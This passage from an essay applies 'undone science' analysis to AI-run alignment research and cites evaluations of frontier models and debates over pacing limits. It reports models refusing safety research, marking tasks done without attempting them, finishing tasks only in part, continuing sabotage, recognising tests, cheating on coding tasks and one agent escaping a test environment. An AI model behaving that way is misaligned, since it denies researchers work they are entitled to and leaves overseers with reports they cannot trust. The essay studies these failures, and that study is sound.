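Later models refused much less. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes a larger set of 297 scenarios, in which models had to complete whole tasks without human help. The institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and an early version of Opus 4.7. The two newest, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, almost never refused. Neither evaluation found a model that started sabotaging research unprompted, though three of the four later models sometimes continued sabotage already under way.

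Models' ability to recognise tests makes all these figures less certain. In the earlier evaluation, Opus 4.5 Preview mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without step-by-step reasoning and 17.1% with it. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% and 36.3%. In the later evaluation, every model could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when asked, and Opus 4.7 raised the possibility unusually often without being asked. A model that suspects a test may refuse because it thinks caution is the right answer, or cooperate because it thinks helpfulness is, so the true refusal rate could be higher or lower than the measured one.

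The decline in refusals may not last. Refusals rose between Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 before falling in later models, so developers can evidently change this behaviour from one model to the next, perhaps without intending to. The institute has kept testing, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the system card for Anthropic's November models, lists a section on the institute's work.

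Developers also decide directly what their models will help with. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a paragraph in its 319-page system card disclosed new limits that made the model less effective at "frontier LLM development", such as building the systems that train large language models. Fortune (2026) reported a backlash from AI researchers within hours. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argues that the border between such work and other AI research, including much alignment research, is unclear. For example, studying how early training shapes a model's goals may require building a training system.

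Silent limits on an agent's help could damage research more than an open refusal. A researcher who gets poor help without knowing it may conclude that the idea was bad and give it up, and may do the same when an agent leaves a task unfinished. In the earlier evaluation, models working alone had a tool for reporting that they had completed a task, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 Preview frequently used it without having attempted the work. After two or three reminders from the simulated system, they sometimes reconsidered whether the task was harmful and began it.

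Kirk, Souly and colleagues found that all four models in the later evaluation sometimes completed tasks only in part, including the two that almost never refused. A model may stop early because the task is too hard, because it misjudges what counts as finished, or because it is reluctant, and the finding by itself doesn't show which. The effect on the research can be the same in each case. Suppose a developer's agents report on 100 possible safety methods and list 60 as failures, but for ten of those the agent ran only the easiest part of the experiment. To whoever plans the next round, those ten partly tested methods will look less promising than methods nobody has tried.

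Good records could prevent this. Wen and colleagues point out that agents log every failed attempt by default, whereas human researchers usually publish only what worked. These logs could reveal abandoned questions, but someone has to read them. Each run at Arcadia Impact produced a couple of hundred batches of code changes full of jargon, and researchers who looked through them often came away with a biased or mistaken idea of what the agents had done.

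## What an undone science analysis of AI-run alignment research would look for

The argument for expecting undone science in AI-run alignment research has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers' targets, and the judgement that agents acquire in training, set the research agenda.
2. Some answers would cost the developer something, or the agents.
3. The choice of questions responds to those costs, or to how easy the answers are to score.
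4. Checking each result does not reveal a missing question.
5. So important questions may go unasked.

Every premise faces a serious objection, and some have much better evidence than others.

### Who sets the agenda

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes an early and a late stage of automation. In the early stage, people set the targets and broad directions, and agents do fairly open-ended work towards them, such as raising a score or building tests. Anthropic's two experiments were of this kind. In the late stage, agents invent new lines of research and new measures of success, while people judge the results and decide where resources go. Bowkis and colleagues compare this role to that of a funding body assessing the outputs of a grant.

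Agents' habits can matter even while people control the computers, because a funding body can choose only among the proposals it receives. If no agent suggests studying some failure, nobody has to turn the study down, just as the Department of Energy never had to reject the field ecologists in Jeon's account. Agents also make smaller choices from the start. An agent that attacks a model to find its faults decides which behaviours to look for, what situation to build and how to present what happened.

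A bigger problem for this premise is that developers don't do all alignment research. The Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million, pays outside researchers to work on alignment. But AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the fund's home page, states that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026. Developers also employ far more people. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey, estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff work on adjusting models by optimising their output, mostly in developers' own teams. It estimates 10 to 50 for making models unlearn dangerous knowledge, which foundations and governments help to fund. The premise therefore describes research inside the companies better than it describes the field as a whole. Outsiders could fill some of the gaps, provided the work doesn't require the companies' data.

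### What an answer can cost

A developer can lose a product because of an unwelcome answer, as OpenAI did after its tests of GPT-6.1 Astra. But a developer also loses money when its models misbehave. In his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith points out that agents that cheat on tests or flatter their users also spoil research on making models more capable. He therefore expects companies to work hard on these problems for commercial reasons.

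This reply works well for failures that waste engineers' time or annoy customers, but less well for failures that customers enjoy or for evidence that a company ought to train its next model more slowly. Carlsmith also sees a limit to the comparison. A flaw in capabilities research may ruin a training run, and the company can try again, but a flaw in the case for a model's safety might not leave anyone a second chance. He lists a shortage of time, staff and computing power among the serious ways that automated alignment research could fail. Arb Research estimates that safety teams make up less than 5% of staff at each of five large AI companies.

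It is much more doubtful that an answer could leave the agents worse off. A study of self-preservation might lead a developer to train that trait out of the next model, but nobody has shown that a model treats this as a loss. In AISI's tests, models refused such work about as often when it concerned another model as when it concerned themselves. The argument doesn't depend on agents having interests, though. Bowkis and colleagues set aside scheming, which they define as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective, and still expect automated research to mislead people.

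### Whether costs or scores drive the choice

There is direct evidence that ease of scoring affects which questions agents get. Chen and colleagues chose failures such as deception partly because public benchmarks measure them. They contrasted these failures with tasks such as scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI work that people cannot easily judge. They also argued that their choice was safer, because fixes are tested against a benchmark and so a reviewer's poor judgement can't let an error through.

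That precaution is sensible, and it would be unfair to call it avoidance, but it can leave the same gap. Whether the gap counts as undone science depends on its cause. If agents skip a question because nobody can score the answer, the gap is an ordinary one, unless unequal power helps explain why nobody built a way to score it. A developer that pays for most of a field's benchmarks can shut out questions, as the official averages did near the refineries, without opposing any particular study.

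The evidence that costs affect the choice is thinner. Strauss and colleagues counted companies' papers but could not separate commercial interest from difficulty or from sincere beliefs about which risks matter most. OpenAI also discussed a finding even though it had led the company to give up a release. An analyst should therefore treat this half of the premise as a hypothesis and test it by comparing threatening questions with harmless ones that are equally hard.

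### Why checking results is not enough

Bowkis and colleagues focus mainly on what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and about which human judgement is systematically flawed. Examples include deciding what an experiment on a small, safe model implies about a dangerous one, and combining many pieces of evidence that share assumptions. In a footnote, they add "steering a body of research", which includes judging whether each direction is worth pursuing and whether the research as a whole is broad enough.

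Suppose agents write a hundred correct papers on eight ways a model can fail. If there is a ninth way, reviewers can approve all the papers without coming across it. Training may make such omissions harder to notice, because agents learn from human approval and the errors that remain tend to be ones reviewers miss. An unasked question is easy to overlook because it doesn't make anything in a paper look wrong. Reviewers who have to get through many papers quickly also have little time to consider what else the agents could have studied.

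Human science has the same weakness, but researchers often do ask the missing questions. Bowkis and colleagues mention the luminiferous aether, a medium for light that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted without good evidence. Physicists gave it up after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905. They could recover because they kept testing their ideas and the mistake did little damage in the meantime. Researchers might discover a mistake about alignment only after a developer had deployed a dangerous system.

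Human science also recovers because when one group overlooks a question, another may ask it. Copies of a single model provide less of this protection because they share weights and training data. If developers trained the model against a reward model (a system that scores its answers), the copies also share the reward model's biases.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much shared blind spots could matter. Suppose ten research groups each have an independent 30% chance of identifying a particular question. The chance that they all miss it is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. Now suppose ten copies of one model also identify a question 30% of the time on average, but their shared training makes them all miss half of all questions. Each copy has an independent 60% chance of identifying any question in the other half. The chance that all ten miss a question is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4¹⁰, or about 50%.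 A thousand copies would do almost no better, because they would all still miss the same half.

Real groups of scientists fall between these cases. They read the same journals and apply to the same funders. Bowkis and colleagues accept that human reviewers also share biases, and say only that shared weights and training "may" make agents' work more alike. Using models from several companies would probably help, but it would help less if the models learned from much the same text.

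### Carlsmith's case for optimism

Carlsmith is more hopeful because he thinks people can judge much alignment research quite well. He sorts research by how people judge it. In "number-go-up" work, they check whether a score improved. In normal science, they ask whether an experiment was sound and what its results predict. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they mostly have to judge by thinking and arguing.

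Carlsmith classes much alignment research as normal science, where people have a good record of recognising progress. Alignment researchers have some advantages over biologists, because they can look inside the thing they study, alter it and repeat experiments at computer speed. Carlsmith argues that if AI agents could do this empirical work as well as the best human experts, developers could use huge amounts of it to find better ways of judging conceptual work.

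In one of his proposed experiments, researchers would keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists who don't know string theory could reproduce them with the model's help. In another, they would plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether AI assistance helps people find them.

A similar design could test whether agents overlook important questions. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents the notes and code from a finished human project that is too recent for the model to know about, and measuring how well they continue it. An analyst could also check whether the agents raise the question that later turned out to matter most. A team of agents that regularly missed such questions would be poorly suited to running a research agenda. But the test can use only questions that somebody eventually asked, so a good score would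 not rule out blind spots that people and agents share.

The two works agree more about the choice of questions than their titles suggest. Carlsmith's optimism is about judging research that already exists. He classes identifying new threats as conceptual work, which he says also helps people choose between empirical projects. He thinks people make these judgements least reliably. The two works mainly disagree about how much depends on such judgements at the start. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that developers can build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher without major conceptual advances, mainly by doing much more of the empirical work they already do. Bowkis and colleagues think that the empirical work also requires difficult judgements throughout. On either view, someone who is good at checking experiments may not notice which ones are missing.

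### Whether cheap research gets undone science done

Cheap agents could also weaken the conclusion directly. Woodhouse and colleagues said that science often goes undone because no group has both the money for it and an interest in it. If an agent costs about $4 an hour, a small charity that wants the research done may no longer need much money. A cheap bucket helped the refinery neighbours in the same way.

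frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues, as Wen and colleagues did, that handing well-defined tasks to agents could free people for vaguer work, but concedes that people still have to decide which numbers are worth raising. Cotton-Barratt draws a practical conclusion from the same prospect: if empirical work is about to become plentiful, specifying what to measure becomes a higher priority now.

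The best reason to doubt that automation will make neglect worse is that it could increase the number of studies on neglected questions even if agendas become narrower. For example, a developer might run 100 alignment studies a year, ten of them on questions with no ready benchmark. If agents let it run 10,000 studies and 1% are on such questions, their share falls from 10% to 1%, but their number rises from ten to 100. Whether that is progress depends on how many new problems the next models bring.

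In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) suggest that safety research may be harder to speed up than capabilities research because safety is harder to measure. They also note that researchers could spend the time saved by automation on capabilities. Cheap labour also doesn't give a charity access to a company's chat logs. Questions that need a developer's private data or have no agreed measure are therefore the most likely to stay neglected as agents become cheaper. If these questions start to get much more attention, that will be good evidence against this prediction.

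### Where the concept strains

Some of the original concept applies easily to AI-run research, such as how standards exclude questions. But sociologists developed the concept by studying people, and an AI agent has no career to protect or grant to renew.

An agent's developer is its funder, employer and teacher. Training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well, much as hiring and promotion reward scientists for certain choices. Most of the evidence about human scientists came from interviews, but experiments are more useful for studying agents. Nobody can test what Joyce, the researcher Jeon describes, would have done in 2001 with a longer contract, but an analyst can give the same agent the same task a hundred times and change one detail.

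An agent may also avoid a topic when nobody gains from the avoidance. Suppose a developer trains a model to be wary of deception, and the model then also declines to help with research on detecting deception. The developer has all the power over that training, but it may want the research as much as anyone. Calling this undone science would stretch the idea of a structural cause, which usually combines power with an interest, or at least with an assumption that suits the powerful. One test is to tell the developer about the refusals. If the next model helps with the research, the gap was probably an accident. If the refusals continue for years despite complaints, and the answers would harm the developer's interests, the structural explanation becomes much more plausible.

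The hardest problem is finding a challenger. People near a refinery could smell the air without knowing any chemistry, but somebody who can't follow a research field is unlikely to see what it leaves out. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the research by hand, they may lose the detailed understanding they need to notice errors, and that a company might also employ far fewer researchers. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' safety assessments to gradually adopt concepts and structures unfamiliar to people.

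If the last people who understand how a developer tests its models leave, their complaints stop even though the developer still isn't testing for some failures. Under the usual definition, undone science could then appear to shrink while ignorance grew, just as it would if residents' groups were banned.

The problem is less severe for questions about how AI affects people. A father can ask whether a chatbot is making his son lonelier without understanding how it was trained. But asking whether all of a company's tests for deception share a false assumption takes technical knowledge, so the challenger would have to be a specialist outside the company, perhaps with help from a different company's model. A developer's own agents could also suggest missing questions, and someone should ask them to. But they are part of the institution under study, and they may miss the same questions as the agents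 whose work they are checking.

As a partial remedy, Bowkis and colleagues propose that an agent periodically condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people have time to read. This could keep specialists informed about the field. But condensing the research can't add questions that it never raised, so some people would still need to do research themselves.

### The records an analyst would need

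An analysis would start from six kinds of record. Developers hold most of them.

| Record | Use | Who holds it | Can outsiders see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set each target, benchmark and reward | Trace each question to a person, team or model | The developer | In part, when it publishes an experiment |
| Who could lose by each answer | Separate threatening questions from harmless ones | The analyst compiles it from product plans, lawsuits and company filings | Mostly |
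| Ideas that agents proposed but nobody ran | Compare what happened to equally promising ideas | The developer, in agents' logs | Rarely |
| Refusals and unfinished tasks | Count them by topic, then repeat some with one detail changed | The developer | Outsiders can run their own tests on released models |
| Computing time spent on each question | See which questions got resources as well as approval | The developer | No, apart from rough company totals |
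| Independent lists of open questions | Find what the developer's agenda lacks | The organisations that write them | Yes |

The list of who could lose from each answer should include more than developers. A safety organisation could lose from a finding that its favourite method doesn't work, and a government institute from a finding that its tests missed something.

An analyst tracing targets needs to know which choices people made and which they left to a model. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies record how they use AI in high-stakes decisions and what they permit it to do, and consider both records fairly feasible. A decision to close a line of safety research would be worth including in these records.

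The record of unused ideas has to start with logs of the ideas rejected before any experiment is run. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. A developer could use such a system to discard weak ideas before testing them. That would save a lot of computing, but the system would predict only success on benchmarks, so it might discard an idea that has no benchmark before a person saw it.

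Public funders already publish a little of this information. AISI reports that the Alignment Project's first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and that it shortlisted 101 and funded 60. AISI also names the winners, so outsiders can work out that at least 740 proposals failed, but not what research those proposals described. A developer could publish the same totals for its agents' ideas, sorted by broad topic, without revealing any methods.

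Computing records are more sensitive. Chan and colleagues think that companies could track how computing is distributed fairly easily, that governments could collect the data in confidence, perhaps as totals for the whole industry, and that outsiders could estimate some of the figures from public sources. An industry total would help show whether safety research is keeping up with capabilities research. It wouldn't show whether a developer used a thousand times more computing on jailbreaks than on some other failure, which is the comparison an undone science analysis needs.

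If developers opened these records, researchers would have better evidence than Frickel or Jeon had. Chan and colleagues note that AI systems leave extensive logs and written reasoning, which makes their work easier to audit than a person's. People would also object to constant monitoring, and agents so far have not.

### Getting inside

In November 2026 OpenAI began to let some outsiders see part of this material. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced projects with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) had argued in September that testing a finished model is too late, partly because many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. The choice of research questions is one of those procedures, and testing a finished model won't reveal it.

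Transluce's project comes closest to an undone science analysis because it will examine the scope of OpenAI's alignment tests as well as their quality. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks on site at OpenAI from early December, with access to a handful of models, selected internal tests and many transcripts from earlier runs. They take no payment, but OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and may ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings.

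These limits matter because a developer's most capable research agents may well be internal models. It is also hard to judge scope from tests that OpenAI selected, since the missing test could be among those it didn't select. But Transluce will report publicly which requests OpenAI approved or declined, which would provide a dated record of what outsiders wanted to examine and couldn't.

Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine their own alignment or their developer's control. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), from Apollo, says it is essential that Apollo has the right to explain the limits of its work. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that require Apollo's reports to list the questions it could not assess, and that bar OpenAI from asking for a redaction simply because a finding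 is unfavourable. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and it sets its own priorities only within that run.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive, and Transluce agrees that it does not have access comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but thinks the programme falls short of the promise.

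*Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) discusses a proposed agreement between the United States and China under which, roughly, everyone could see whatever any AI researcher sees and run any experiment that any AI researcher can run. An analyst could then read the discarded ideas and test them. The agreement would also give every developer its competitors' methods, which is what Anthropic said it wanted to prevent when it redacted METR's evidence. Without an agreement that binds them all, no company has much reason to open its research first.

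### Comparing the agenda with other lists

Anyone can begin the last step today, because several organisations publish lists of what alignment researchers ought to study. An analyst would split each list into separate questions and mark each question as studied, proposed but not run, refused, or absent from the developer's records. Ideally, the people who split the lists would not have seen the developer's agenda.

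The Alignment Project says it deliberately chose areas that the AI safety community underrates, so its list is a good place to look for neglected work. One part of the list, AISI's *Learning Theory*, separates established problems from new questions on which AISI knows of no prior work. One new question is how quickly models forget safety constraints when developers keep training them. An analyst could check in a year which of these questions AI agents had taken up.

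Arb Research covers more research. Its team processed every alignment paper on the main preprint server and a year of Alignment Forum posts, and it also tracks work that didn't succeed. But the team spent only about two hours on each entry, used only public information, and admits that it mostly captures problems someone can already write a paper about.

Anthropic's 2025 *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* shows what a developer's own staff thought worth doing. Anthropic wanted to see progress on many of these directions but lacked the capacity to pursue them. Under scalable oversight, it lists weak-to-strong generalisation alongside problems such as telling whether a model is being honest when nobody can check its answer. In April 2026 Anthropic's agents took up the weak-to-strong problem, which has a natural score. In August Chen and colleagues said the failures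 they benchmarked were not problems like scalable oversight. This is what we would expect to see if questions were chosen for ease of scoring, but two experiments are far too few to establish a pattern.

The lists are less independent than they look. Anthropic is one of the Alignment Project's backers, AISI's *Our priority research areas* refers applicants to Anthropic's list for more ideas, and Arb Research counts Anthropic's recommendations among the year's outputs. If all three lists omit a question, the reason may only be that their writers read one another. The Alignment Project also says that it gives the most detail on areas where its own teams and collaborators have worked, such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides for a judge.

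The three lists also share an idea of what the field is for. Anthropic's list is about preventing catastrophes and focuses on research that "AI developers will find useful". Arb Research's list leaves out misuse, policy and AI rights. The Alignment Project aims to stop AI systems from taking actions that endanger collective security. A developer could work through all three lists and still ignore a harm that its customers complain about every day. An analyst therefore needs at least one more list, drawn from complaints, lawsuits and interviews with people who use these systems or live with someone who does.

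## Alignment questions that would probably go unasked

If AI agents do most of the alignment research at AI companies, six questions will probably get much less work than they deserve:

1. What result would justify stopping the development of more capable models, or the alignment research programme itself?
2. How do AI products affect people who use them for years?
3. Would a wholly different way of building AI be safer?
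4. Do the research agents share the flaws they study?
5. Do the benchmarks that agents improve measure alignment at all?
6. What do people owe AI systems, if anything?

These are predictions, made in December 2026, and none of the six questions is an established case of undone science. People already ask all of them, and researchers have begun work on several. Developers' agents will probably produce many studies of problems where results can be scored and very few studies of these questions, either because an answer could seriously harm somebody's interests or because nobody knows how to score one.

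### A result that would justify stopping

Medical researchers often decide before a trial which results would make them end it early. An AI developer could do the same. It might plant hidden goals in 50 copies of a model, and agree beforehand to stop training stronger models if its auditors found the goals in fewer than 45 copies. It could also agree to stop relying on alignment work by research agents if two years of that work hadn't improved the auditors' record.

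An agent working to raise a score is unlikely to propose such a rule, since ending a programme doesn't improve any benchmark. If the rule were applied, the developer could lose its next product, and its safety researchers could lose their programme. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that the risks of AI will never be zero but writes that "with the right choices, we can make them very small". Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei has to believe this, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of building the most advanced models while setting an example to competitors. A company in that position has little reason to ask what evidence would show that the risks can't be made small.

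Yet OpenAI and Anthropic have recently come close to asking such questions in public. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed "common limits" that developers would commit not to cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his example of a milestone, a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Pachocki also warned that the next models may have important capabilities that nobody is testing for.

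On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they would loosen the limits as safety methods improve and require proof of adequate safeguards at each step. They also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

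OpenAI suggested perplexity as the shared measure. Perplexity describes how badly a model predicts text, which it reads in tokens (words or pieces of words). For a text of *N* tokens, developers first calculate the loss:

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Perplexity is *e* to the power *L*, so a model that predicts text better has a lower loss and a lower perplexity.

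Companies can't compare these figures directly. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. If two models predict the same text equally well, with a total loss of 3,000, but one divides the text into 1,300 tokens and the other into 2,000, their losses per token are 2.3 and 1.5.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered OpenAI on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One is that loss comes from the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text, so it doesn't reflect what the model gains in the second stage, reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for things like solving problems.

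*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have a loss of about 0.90 but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.88, but scores only 137. A lower limit of 0.89 on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

Kaplan's other objections concern how companies would react. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) explains that a company could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. A limit on the first stage would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) adds Kaplan's point that companies could spend the delay finding better ways to train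 models. Kaplan would rather track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

Outside critics raised similar problems two days earlier. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It gives Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite and it would pass any limit. They also expect unused training methods to accumulate during a pause, which would let a company that broke the limit catch up very quickly. They still favour a limit if a reasonable third party enforces it, and think a third party could fairly easily make a shared set of texts for comparing companies.

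Most of this debate is about how to measure capability. A limit needs such a measure, but even a perfect one wouldn't determine which safety finding should stop development.

The exchange is still good evidence against the prediction, because senior people at two developers are proposing restraints that would cost their own companies money. Both companies have also slowed their own work. OpenAI wrote that it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment, "at a real competitive cost". According to Faisal, Anthropic delayed the start of training its next model by six weeks in late November. People at the top of the industry are therefore asking when to halt development, even if they haven't answered. But their proposals concern how capable models may become. They don't specify a result that would lead a developer to conclude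 that AI-run alignment research had failed, so this narrower question stays on the list.

### Testing the question against the definition

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al.) describes AI-run alignment research as a chain. Each generation of agents helps estimate the chance that the next is scheming, and the developer deploys the next generation if that chance is low enough. The paper sets aside the case where the programme fails to find a way of aligning the next model, because the developer would know that it had failed. But without a rule agreed in advance for deciding when the programme has failed, a developer could go on mistaking failure for slow progress.

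Some of the work on such a rule is simple arithmetic. Suppose each new generation has a 1% chance of scheming, independently of the others, when the developer deploys it. The chance that at least one of ten generations is scheming is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. If the chance is 5% for each generation, the chance over ten is about 40%. A developer willing to accept 10% over ten generations should therefore stop when it can't get the estimate for a new generation down to 1%. Checking whether the estimates are accurate is harder. A developer may already have a private rule like this, in which case the research has been done but kept secret.

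*Can somebody state the question?* Yes, but it takes some care, because asking what would justify stopping mixes a question of fact with a judgement about acceptable risk. Researchers can measure how often auditors miss a planted goal, but people have to decide what miss rate is acceptable.

*Does somebody outside the dominant institutions want the answer?* The evidence for this is weaker than one might expect. Larsen and colleagues, of the AI Futures Project, are outsiders, but they think the case for slowing down is already clear and are asking for a slowdown rather than for research into what would justify one. Mowshowitz comes closer. He questions whether Anthropic can make the risks acceptable, and a stopping rule would test Anthropic's belief that it can.

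*Does the absence have a structural cause?* Developers decide what the programme studies and when it ends, so power over the question is plainly unequal, and OpenAI's remark about its September pause confirms that stopping is expensive. But the difficulty of the question could alone explain the neglect. An analyst could compare it with an equally hard question that threatens developers less, such as how to combine several pieces of evidence that rest on the same assumptions. If developers assigned many agents to that question and none to stopping rules, the expense of stopping would explain the neglect better than difficulty does. Until somebody makes such a comparison, the structural cause is plausible but unproven.

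An answer would almost certainly benefit people beyond the dominant group. A dangerous model could harm people who have never used it, and they would benefit if its developer stopped in time. Stopping for no good reason would also hurt people because, as Altman and Brockman point out, AI is helping to find treatments for diseases. A well-tested rule for when to stop would reduce both mistakes.

The question has therefore been stated, and answering it would be beneficial. Research on it is probably missing, at least in public, but the evidence for an outside challenger and a structural cause is incomplete. For now, the question is only a reasonable candidate for undone science.

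### Effects on people over years

If a long study found that a chatbot made people lonelier or worse at thinking for themselves, its developer could lose customers, lawsuits and products. Developers also hold the conversation logs that would make such a study much more informative. Strauss and colleagues partly blame commercial incentives for the shortage of research on deployed products. They also complain that when companies do disclose risks, they concentrate on malicious users and ignore profitable uses that may cause as much harm.

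Some research exists. In 2025 OpenAI worked with the MIT Media Lab on a four-week trial in which nearly a thousand people used ChatGPT every day. Those who used it more tended to be lonelier at the end, though the trial couldn't show that the extra use caused their loneliness. Anthropic has a tool called Clio for studying conversations without exposing private details, but Strauss and colleagues point out that it covers only people who use Anthropic's own app, not those who reach the model through another company's product.

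Four weeks is too short to find out what happens to a teenager who confides in a chatbot from age 13 to 18. Research agents can speed up the analysis, but collecting the data would still take five years. By then the developer would have replaced the model many times, and the researchers might struggle to find similar teenagers who had never used a chatbot. They could partly solve this by recruiting several thousand families now, offering a random half of them help to use chatbots less, and questioning everyone each year. With the families' consent, they could also read the chat logs to see what the teenagers had talked about.

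Universities can run surveys like this without a developer's permission, so part of the work may get done or already be under way. Developers' alignment agents are unlikely to do it, because their benchmarks score how a model behaves in a conversation, and a chatbot could behave well in every conversation and still take up too much of someone's life. Strauss and colleagues want researchers to have access to the logs, and the families suing Character.ai have an obvious reason to want the answer. Unlike most of the other questions, this one has outside challengers and a clear structural obstacle.

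### A different way of building AI

Most alignment research starts from a model that a company has already decided to build. Arb Research lists assumptions behind the most heavily staffed approach, which adjusts language models by optimising their output. One is that language models don't seem very dangerous and might lead to human-level AI. Another is that the capabilities that matter are harder to achieve than alignment. If such assumptions are wrong, better ways of adjusting these models may not be enough, and a safer design might help more than any number of adjustments.

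Such a finding could hurt every developer. Like the companies that spent most of a century investing in chlorine, developers have committed their money and trained staff to one method. Research agents are also in a poor position to raise the question. In Anthropic's experiments, an agent that concluded the company should have built something else would have scored nothing.

Some researchers do pursue this question. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, founded a non-profit called LawZero in 2025 to develop "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict things without pursuing goals of its own. This is serious work on an alternative, done outside the large companies. Scientist AI will be hard to judge fairly, because a design that has received a tiny fraction of the money will probably look less capable for years, whether or not it is safer.

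Kaplan's reply to OpenAI raises a smaller version of the question. If reinforcement learning carries more risk of misalignment, would an equally capable model trained with less of it be safer? Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, according to 凤凰网, and evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. But reinforcement learning accounts for much of the rise from GPT-4o's score of 127 to o3's 149, so giving it up would mean losing much of that gain.

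Agents could investigate this by training two small models to the same level of ability, one mostly by predicting text and the other mostly by reinforcement learning, then comparing how often each misbehaves. In related work, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. One of its seven authors is from OpenAI and another is from Anthropic, so developers evidently allow some research into the weaknesses of their main method, though a wholly different design is a much bigger threat to them.

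### Agents that share the flaw they study

An agent may be bad at studying a flaw it has. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. If a developer asks such a model to study cheating, the model may cheat on the research. It may also make mistakes that a person wouldn't. In one of their examples, an agent names a scheming test file "scheming_test.py", which can be read by the model being tested, even though that model isn't supposed to know about the test.

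A shared assumption is more likely than a developer's self-interest to keep a flaw shared by AI agents from being studied. If agents and the people checking them both mistake overconfident reports for good ones, neither will think to look for overconfidence. The UK AI Security Institute has tested whether models sabotage safety research, but an honest agent with a blind spot could pass those tests. A developer that found a shared flaw might have to throw away months of research, and outside institutes that had relied on the same model would lose too, but the developer would still have a reason to look, because misleading results waste its money.

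A fairly cheap experiment could measure the problem. Researchers would train a copy of an agent to be overconfident, then ask it and the original to find faults that they had planted in other models. With invented results:

| Agent | Planted overconfidence found | Planted privacy leaks found |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 80% |
| Trained to be overconfident | 50% | 75% |

After the training, the agent did 30 percentage points worse on its own flaw and 5 points worse on another, so about 25 points of the drop come from sharing the flaw and not from being a worse researcher in general. The Apollo Research paper looks at how training makes such traits spread, but it doesn't test whether a flawed agent can study them. Bowkis and colleagues already warn about errors that agents share. The experiment would need no private user data and would give a clear number, so agents could run it themselves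 if somebody asked them to.

### Whether the benchmarks measure alignment

If the benchmarks don't measure alignment, AI agents could improve every score without making the models any safer. The companies and researchers who publish those scores would lose most from finding this out. An agent would have difficulty even asking whether a benchmark measures alignment, because that benchmark is its only measure of success.

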